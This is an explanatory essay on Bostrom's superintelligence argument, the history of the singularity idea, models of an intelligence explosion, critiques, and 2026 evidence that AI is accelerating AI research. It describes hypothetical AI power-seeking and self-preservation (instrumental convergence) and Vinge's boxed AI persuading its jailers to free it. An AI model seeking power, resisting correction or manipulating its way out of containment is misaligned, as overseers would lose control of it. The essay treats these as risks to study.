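# Bostrom's superintelligence argument, the singularity, and the charge that AI catastrophe scenarios are nihilistic

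## What did Bostrom argue, and what is the singularity?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 and ran it until it closed in 2024. In *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), he argued that people may build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, that this could happen quickly once machines reach roughly human level, and that the machine might then pursue its own goals and end human control of the future. Much of the story around this argument comes from the older idea of the technological singularity, a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee what comes after it. Bostrom adopted one part of that idea and rejected most of the rest, though readers often treat the two as the same.

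### Superintelligence and existential risk

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a superintelligence as a single intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" at nearly everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with other people. The definition allows any physical form, such as a single computer, a network of computers or living brain tissue in a laboratory.

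This is a demanding standard. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fails it because it could do only one thing and, in Bostrom's judgement, was not vastly better than the best humans even at that. Modern chess engines are vastly better, but they still do only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community also fail. They achieve things that no single person could, but they are too loosely knit to count as one intellect, and they do worse than an individual at plenty of tasks. Bostrom points out, for example, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His definition therefore excludes large firms and states, which people sometimes cite in reply to him as superhuman agents that humanity already lives alongside, though one can dispute the definition.

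Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He contrasted this with disasters that humanity could endure. A world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from either. The definition therefore depends more on permanence than on the number of dead. A future in which every human being survives but machines hold all the power forever would plausibly qualify. Summaries of Bostrom often leave out the second half of the definition. Betz's careful map of the book's reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (2017), describes existential catastrophe as "the extinction of human civilization", which is narrower than Bostrom's definition.

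### The singularity before Bostrom

The idea of runaway technological progress is more than a century old. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". Adams later predicted that the curve of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam reported a conversation in which his colleague, the mathematician John von Neumann, spoke of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Alan Turing, unlike Adams and von Neumann, was thinking of superhuman machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes him in 1951 predicting that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take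 control".

The mechanism came from I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

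The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Today's warnings about superintelligence rest on Good's reasoning, although he was not warning against the machine and feared that it might come too late.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the idea famous and darker. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which is four years from now. He saw several routes to it: a computer or a network that "wakes up", people who merge closely with their computers, and biological improvement of the brain. After that,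 he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel this, as "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because each advance in automation brings so great an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely lets someone else get there first. He didn't think people could keep the machine locked up either. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge wrote that if he was wrong about the singularity, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

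Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who now works at Google, brought the word "singularity" to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he restates his theory that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and calculates that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation. Fisher and Severini explain that, on Kurzweil's account, any single technology eventually reaches its limits, but another then takes over and the overall trend continues. He extrapolates from such trends to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity around 2045. By "Singularity" he means that people will merge with AI and multiply their own intelligence millions of times. His version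 is optimistic because this merger keeps humanity from being left behind.

### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s, these writers did not all mean the same thing by "the singularity." Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about it into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

One school, Kurzweil's, is about accelerating change. It holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong form adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. Another school, Vinge's, holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, the world after them is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing where Deep Blue will move would require playing chess as well as Deep Blue. The third school,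 which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, is about the intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds make still smarter minds. In its strong form, this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction.

The three ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms, and Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mashed them together. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to the year 2099 is predicting what Vinge's school calls unpredictable, and is also assuming that smarter-than-human designers would not speed up the trend. Yudkowsky mocked a fourth meaning, which he called "apocalyptism", as the impression of people who have read a blog post about a newspaper article and concluded that the whole idea is a religion for geeks.

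Bostrom's view is closest to Good's. In his 2003 essay he used the phrase "singularity hypothesis" for the possibility that the jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days instead of years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity", complaining that it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations", and kept only the intelligence explosion. He also departed from Kurzweil's method, writing that his case did not depend on fitting curves. He put little weight on the growth curves that open the first chapter, which cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would mean a doubling about every two weeks. He pointed out that since the 1940s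 forecasters have kept placing human-level AI about twenty years away.

Fisher and Severini doubt that Bostrom fully left behind the belief that history has a direction, and they cite his book as an example of how that belief can return in a more cautious argument. They have a point about the opening chapter, but the core argument does not depend on it.

Bostrom has to disagree with Vinge for a different reason. He predicts what a superintelligence would do, which would be impossible if the future beyond it were completely unpredictable. But he may still be able to accept that some of it is unpredictable, as in chess, where a spectator can predict that Deep Blue will win without knowing its next move.

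### The argument of *Superintelligence*

The book is long and digressive, and Bostrom never sets its argument out as a list. Reconstructions differ in detail, but the core runs like this:

1. Machines can reach human-level general intelligence. Bostrom names no date, but thinks the prospect realistic enough to prepare for.
2. A machine at about that level could improve quickly. Building AI is itself an intellectual task, so each gain may help to produce the next, and Bostrom offers a simple growth model of the process.
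3. The first system to make the leap could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no power on Earth could stop it from doing as it pleased.
4. Its goals need not be ours. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim that Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.
5. Most final goals would give it reasons to acquire power. Resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any purpose, so very different agents would seek them; the name for this is instrumental convergence.
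6. Existential catastrophe is therefore a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion.

The argument needs both premises 1 to 3, which concern what the machine could do, and premises 4 and 5, which concern what it would do. A reader who accepts only the first three should expect an extremely powerful system that might serve its owners well or badly, depending on the owners.

The conclusion is weaker than its reputation, because "plausible" does not mean certain and "default" means what would happen if nobody found a way to prevent it. Betz's map treats the intelligence explosion itself only as "a serious possibility". Bostrom also did not hold that a superintelligence must be hostile. In 2003 he found nothing implausible in one whose highest goal was to serve humanity and which had no wish to "liberate" itself. He found it equally possible that one would care only about manufacturing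 paperclips and would resist every attempt to change its mind. In the words of the publisher's description of *Superintelligence*, "we get to make the first move", since people would choose the starting conditions.

Readers have tended to overstate Bostrom's claims. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a hostile talk by the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, presents Bostrom as arguing that an intelligence explosion is "both dangerous and inevitable". Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* takes "orthogonal" to mean at variance with human goals, but the orthogonality thesis is only that intelligence and goals are independent.

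Others have extended the chain. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), adds a step in which the machine takes over all or most of the reachable universe for its own purposes. It then adds practical premises: work on AI safety has some real chance of lowering the risk, the stakes are enormous, and the movement should therefore spend heavily on such work. The essay concedes that Bostrom barely discusses these last steps, but they still matter historically because they turned his argument into a reason to give money.

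### Who took it up

Despite its density, *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* best-seller. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Elon Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", Bill Gates recommended the book, and Stephen Hawking echoed its warning. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit thought it important. Khatchadourian did not consider the book deeply original. He credited Bostrom with bringing the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed on the fringes of the internet among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and death. Bostrom had been a transhumanist since the 1990s.

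AI researchers were mostly unimpressed at the time. Oren Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars.

That consensus did not last. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Many senior researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped start the AI boom. Fisher and Severini recount that within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings of AI's own developers and proposed steps towards global governance.

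Yudkowsky went much further than Bostrom, treating catastrophe as close to certain rather than as a plausible default. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers predict that smarter-than-human AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it arrives this decade. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the same case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

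Bostrom moved the other way, or at least changed the question. His *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for if technology solved all their practical problems. Al-Sibai (2025) reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* that he said of AI progress, "it's all happening now". Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) answers Yudkowsky and Soares directly. He argues that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies as well, of age and illness, at a rate of 170,000 people a day. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

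In the paper's simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a friendly superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. The limit is this high mainly because the model uses 1,400 years. If success brought only 60 years of remaining life, the limit would be one third.

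The calculation also counts only people who already exist, so it leaves out future generations, and existential risk looks worst when they are counted. Bostrom acknowledges this in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he warns that other important factors would affect the best date overall. For many settings of the model, Bostrom, the philosopher most closely associated with AI doom, advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, rather than stopping.

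### Three ways to object

Critics of this body of ideas often talk past its defenders, and past each other, because they are making different kinds of objection.

Some critics hold that a premise is false. For example, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom switches between three senses of "intelligence" as the argument requires, and that no single sense makes all the premises likely at once. If this objection succeeds, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, even if the people who believed it were sincere and well-meaning.

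Other critics say the story spreads for reasons unrelated to evidence. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the dispute only seems to concern technology and "is really about religion", a way for people to cope with the human condition. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, focuses instead on power, describing technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to keep everyone safe from it. Either account could be right about the believers without showing that the argument's premises are false, since people can accept a true claim for bad reasons. But such accounts can give outsiders reason to put less weight on the believers' confidence.

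Critics also charge that the outlook expresses a bad view of human life. Fisher and Severini cite the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who see a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics behind techno-optimism and its transhumanism. Other critics use the word nihilism, sometimes strictly, for the view that nothing has value or meaning, and sometimes loosely, for despair or for contempt towards ordinary human beings. Better forecasts cannot settle this kind of charge, because someone could correctly predict the end of humanity and still be wrong about what would be lost.

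## Could machine intelligence grow explosively?

Bostrom's expectation of a rapid leap depends on each gain in a machine's ability to build AI helping to produce a larger one. Progress would then accelerate, whereas it would slow down if each gain led to a smaller one. By late 2026 there is good evidence that AI speeds up the work of building AI, which was speculation when Bostrom wrote, but nobody yet knows whether the gains get larger from one round to the next.

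### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could out-design people. That conclusion needs more premises. A machine that designs better than any person will produce better designs than people do, but those designs need not be much better than the machine itself. Its successor need not be able to repeat the improvement, and the process need not be quick. For example, a machine with twice the ability of the best engineers may face a problem three times as hard as the one they solved.

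In 2010 David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, supplied a missing premise. This was the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least as large an increase, in proportion, in the ability to build intelligent machines. He used it to argue that machines as intelligent as people would lead to machines at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

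Whether machine intelligence grows explosively depends on how the percentage gain changes from one generation to the next. If each generation of machines builds a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, then after 73 generations the latest machine is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first. If the gain instead shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10 per cent to 9 to 8.1 and so on, the machines keep improving for ever but never get past about 2.65 times the starting level.

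Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that Alan Turing, whom he takes to have been only somewhat better at design than the average person, designed the computer, while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers. These are good objections. Still, Chalmers claimed more than he needed, because the thesis only has to hold until machines are far beyond people.

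### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the matter as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort devoted to improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by a given amount. If optimization power stays high and recalcitrance stays low for long enough, an intelligence explosion follows.

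Effort might rise because the machine can eventually contribute to the work. The case for low recalcitrance is harder to make, and Bostrom offered five reasons for it. If the first human-level AI is a computer copy of a human brain, engineers could quickly find ways to simplify it. A system could absorb far more knowledge, such as the whole Library of Congress. Its owners could run it on more and faster hardware. A single missing insight might be all that separates an ordinary program from a superintelligent one. Or a system's general reasoning might become good enough to drive its further improvement.

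Thorstad accepts that the brain copies, the extra knowledge and the extra hardware would all bring gains, but sees no reason to think those gains would be large and lasting enough to cause an explosion. Humanity has had the Library of Congress for a long time, and the gains from it have been limited. He regards the missing insight and the self-driving reasoner as restatements of the hope that an explosion will happen, not as evidence for it. That was a fair verdict on the reasoner in 2014, but it is less fair now because researchers can measure how much AI systems contribute to AI research.

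### A worked example

A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a machine's intelligence, *I*, starts at 1 and grows according to d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*p*, where *p* represents the returns to intelligence in producing more intelligence. The table gives *I* at three later times.

| *p* | *t* = 1 | *t* = 5 | *t* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 58 | 1,024 |
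| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | – | – |

When *p* is below 1, the machine keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. When *p* is 1, growth is exponential, with the same percentage gain in every period. When *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the percentage growth rate keeps rising and *I* reaches infinity in a finite time.

Bostrom's formula fits the same scheme. When design effort is proportional to the machine's intelligence, *p* depends on recalcitrance. It is 1 if recalcitrance stays constant and 0.5 if recalcitrance rises with the square root of *I*. Bostrom's own model assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so each further unit of intelligence is half as hard to gain when the machine is twice as intelligent, and *p* is 2. He adds a constant contribution from human engineers, who on their own had been doubling the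 system's intelligence every 18 months. From the time the machine contributes as much as they do, its intelligence takes 7.5 months to double and just under 18 months to grow a thousandfold, and it becomes infinite at 18 months.

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so *p* must eventually fall in any real case. Bostrom's argument depends on whether *p* stays high until machines are much more intelligent than people.

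The exponent also doesn't determine speed, because the equation leaves the unit of time open. If the unit is a month, even *p* = 0.5 produces a thousandfold gain in about five years, whereas if it is a century, *p* = 2 takes a hundred years to reach infinity. So someone can reject the explosion and still expect an upheaval. Bostrom classed a takeoff over months or years as "moderate" and reserved "fast" for one over minutes, hours or days.

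The rows for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 matter most for the evidence below. At *t* = 1 they differ by about 10 per cent, a gap that could easily be missed in real data on AI progress. By *t* = 10 the machine in the 0.9 row has improved a thousandfold, while the one in the 1.1 row has gone to infinity.

### Is the claim too extraordinary?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human-level general intelligence. His five objections are all about growth beyond that point. The first is that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude is very rare, so anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence.

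He gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 a well-known hyperbolic model projected that it would become infinite by 2026. As of 2026, demographers instead expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Population growth is a good example, but it doesn't carry over neatly to AI. It slowed largely because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer and better educated. Nothing similar seems likely to hold back the number of AI systems, since the more useful a system becomes, the more reason its owner has to run another copy. A defender can also accept the burden of proof and make a smaller claim. An explosion that ended at a hundred times human ability would be enough for Bostrom's argument, even if it would disappoint some believers in the singularity.

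### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, much as fishing gets harder in a pond that nobody restocks. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad adds that an artificial researcher would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it.

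Thorstad's closest example to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, maintaining this pace took eighteen times as much research effort as it had in 1971. He uses the figure against Bostrom, who had supported his model by assuming that roughly constant effort produced such doublings.

Thorstad is right about the history, but his correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, the transistor count doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had done their own research, in proportion to their transistor counts, *p* would have been about 1.8 instead of Bostrom's 2, and growth would still have exploded. The weak point is a separate assumption,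 that a chip's research ability rises in proportion to its transistor count.

The growing difficulty of finding ideas would prevent an explosion only if it outpaced what the growing workforce could make up for. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a self-sustaining loop in software needs each doubling of research effort to at least double the software's performance or efficiency. They contrast this with the photocopier, which helped Xerox's engineers work a little faster on the next photocopier and then made no further difference. Studies of several kinds of software suggest that the returns are usually high enough, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

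A more recent estimate is almost exactly on the borderline. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the growth of research staff with the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and staff at the leading laboratories by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07, and any ratio above 1 corresponds to *p* above 1.

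This margin is very small. The efficiency figure pools four estimates, and the one closest to what the author wants to measure comes from a small set of open models over a short period. Using that estimate alone would raise the ratio to 1.36. But laboratories gave their researchers far more computing power during these years, and if that produced part of the improvement, the return to research labour is lower than 1.07.

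### Bottlenecks

An algorithm or research project has many steps, and a machine may speed up some of them but not others. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster, a calculation Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. In AI, the slow steps might include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity.

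Experiments are another slow step. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that look for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. The more intelligent agents were better at choosing what to test, but their tests ran no faster. With quick tests, as in software, an agent that always chose correctly finished in 9.4 units of time. When each test took a hundred times as long, as it might in a physical laboratory, the same agent needed 902.

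Luuk's model leaves out one of a good scientist's main advantages, which is being able to find a cheaper test or work out the answer without one. But the general point is sound, because an AI system cannot get the results of a drug trial by reasoning alone.

Luuk concedes that bottlenecks are weaker in purely digital work, and most AI research is digital, though researchers still have to wait while they test their ideas on large numbers of expensive chips. Part of the reply to Thorstad is that even limited acceleration would be alarming. A bottleneck that capped progress at ten times its former speed would rule out infinite growth, but AI would still advance by a decade every year. Researchers also have good reason to work around the slowest step, for example by running smaller experiments, so even if a tenth of the work can't be sped up at first, that may change.

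### Physical limits

Some obstacles are physical. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much power through them. New chip factories also cost billions of dollars. Thorstad takes the decline of Moore's law as a warning that any route to better AI will meet resource constraints that are hard to get around.

Nobody serious disputes that growth has limits, so the useful question is where they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow about 10,000 times larger, probably within a decade, before they run into power supply and other constraints. They see much more room for improvement in software. A person learns what they know by adulthood with the equivalent of perhaps 10^24 computer operations. If a future language model needed 10^29 operations to reach the same level, it would learn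 100,000 times less efficiently than a brain. Even brains are unlikely to be the best possible learners, since they had to be made of cells.

The calculation is rough, and the comparison between brains and computers is controversial, but the result makes it hard to believe that human intelligence is just below a physical limit. However, it shows only that there is room for improvement, without identifying a mechanism that would produce it. A process with *p* of 0.5 has the same room for improvement.

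### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

Thorstad's last and most interesting objection concerns what *I* measures. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and hardly anyone would say they did. He cites a survey of computing in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If that holds in general, even exponential growth in intelligence requires computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

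Thorstad invites defenders of explosive growth to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. In chess and Go, the odds of winning can be such a measure. Players' strength in these games is given as an Elo rating, on a logarithmic scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. If a player's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. This measure is of little use for tasks such as weather forecasting.

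The same history can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, which is a problem for everybody in this debate. The exponent *p* has no definite meaning until someone defines *I*. The natural choice for this argument is research output, measured by how many human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. On that measure, modest differences in underlying ability can matter a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

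That evidence is only suggestive, because a few exceptional researchers may owe their results to luck, good colleagues or an early start. The objection still has force against anyone who treats a trend in chip performance as a trend in intelligence.

### How fast is AI research effort growing?

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate AI research effort instead of intelligence. They define this effort as the research-relevant thinking that all running AI systems do, measured in equivalent human researchers.

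The estimate combines the falling price of running AI models with the growing supply of chips to run them. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount. The price had fallen 500-fold, or roughly tenfold a year, while the supply of chips for running models grew about 2.5 times a year. Multiplied together, these rates mean the world could run 25 times as many AI systems of a given quality each year. Improvements that developers make after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, might raise the figure to 75. By comparison, the effective number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent a year.

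At present AI does only part of the world's research, so this growth has a limited effect on the total. If AI effort equals human effort and keeps growing at the same rate, it will almost immediately make up most of the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, even without assuming a software loop. In their moderate scenario, growth in training slows as companies approach the limits on scaling, but AI research effort still grows more than tenfold a year over the decade. With a software loop, it grows about fortyfold a year.

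Growth this fast makes the objection that ideas get harder to find look weaker. Sustaining Moore's law for four decades took an eighteenfold rise in research effort. If effort grew 25-fold a year, the same rise would take less than a year.

Later work gives similar rates for the ingredients. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of "effective compute", which combines more hardware with more efficient algorithms, at about tenfold a year and calls this conservative. But the figure of 25 assumes that 25 times as many AI systems make 25 times the contribution, which MacAskill and Moorhouse admit is open to disagreement. Many copies of the same system may all produce the same ideas. The growth also comes mostly from companies spending more on chips and engineers, which would happen without any feedback. It therefore supports the prediction of rapid change much better than it supports a high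 value of *p*.

### The record to late 2026

Until recently there was little self-improvement in AI systems to measure. El Louadi's November 2025 review held that nobody had yet observed it in a sustained form. That was a reasonable description of the published evidence, but it soon became outdated.

The most important new source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that tests advanced AI systems, and Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

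METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

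There are several reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that messier work may not have sped up as much. Readers also cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help other developers move faster.

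Even so, the result surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop. Mowshowitz says outsiders were slow to notice because, with public models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump and no change in the underlying pace. The steady acceleration shows up when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased internal models.

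Anthropic's own statements came within days. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in the company's safety policy. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the reason: "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The company added that it was not relying on its observations of current models. A document dated one day earlier had placed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, but described that assessment as uncertain.

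Anthropic's announcement is a forecast, and a company that wants to sell shares has some reason to make its technology sound powerful, so METR's outside view carries more weight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

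### How much faster do the researchers work?

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the pace of research work. Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so to double the overall pace on their own, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, a factor of four to nine.

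The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain that pace. Cotra's guess for today is a speed-up of about tenfold, which would be like every researcher living through ten days for each day in the outside world. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of twelvefold.

The agreement is striking but not very strong evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's figure depends on an assumed formula. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, argues that a large rise in the amount of code a company writes produces a much smaller rise in research progress. If programming used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half has not changed, even instantaneous programming only doubles useful work. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Their dispute is about Thorstad's bottleneck objection, which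 can now be tested on a particular company.

Cotra warns that the naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up produces another, leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders have to take METR's finding on trust.

### Why twice as fast need not mean an explosion

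In the bare equation, a rising percentage growth rate means that *p* is above 1. But METR's finding is not enough to show an explosion, because the equation has only one input, while a real AI company also relies on people and chips, and AI has only recently begun to contribute alongside them.

Suppose that hiring and new chips alone would make AI improve at a rate *g*, and that better AI also speeds up AI research, so that each unit of growth adds a further *f* units. The added growth has the same effect, so the total rate is *g* × (1 + *f* + *f*² + …). When *f* is below 1, this sum settles at *g* ÷ (1 − *f*). If *f* is one half, for example, progress becomes twice as fast and then stays at that pace. The sum grows without limit only if *f* is 1 or more, which corresponds to an explosion.

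A real feedback loop only half as strong as an explosion requires would thus double the pace, which would then level off. A loop with *f* above 1 would also reach a doubling, but the pace would keep rising. A year of data gives only one comparison between an old pace and a new one, which is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Better measurement would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

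### What the supply of chips implies

AI systems that research AI need chips both to run on and for their experiments. Better software lets a company run more of these systems on the same chips, but at least at first it doesn't produce more chips for experiments, because somebody has to build the factories and power stations.

If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a company that doubles its AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips raises its total research input by only about 40 per cent. For software progress to become explosive, each doubling of total input must then bring two doublings of efficiency. The published estimate is close to one doubling.

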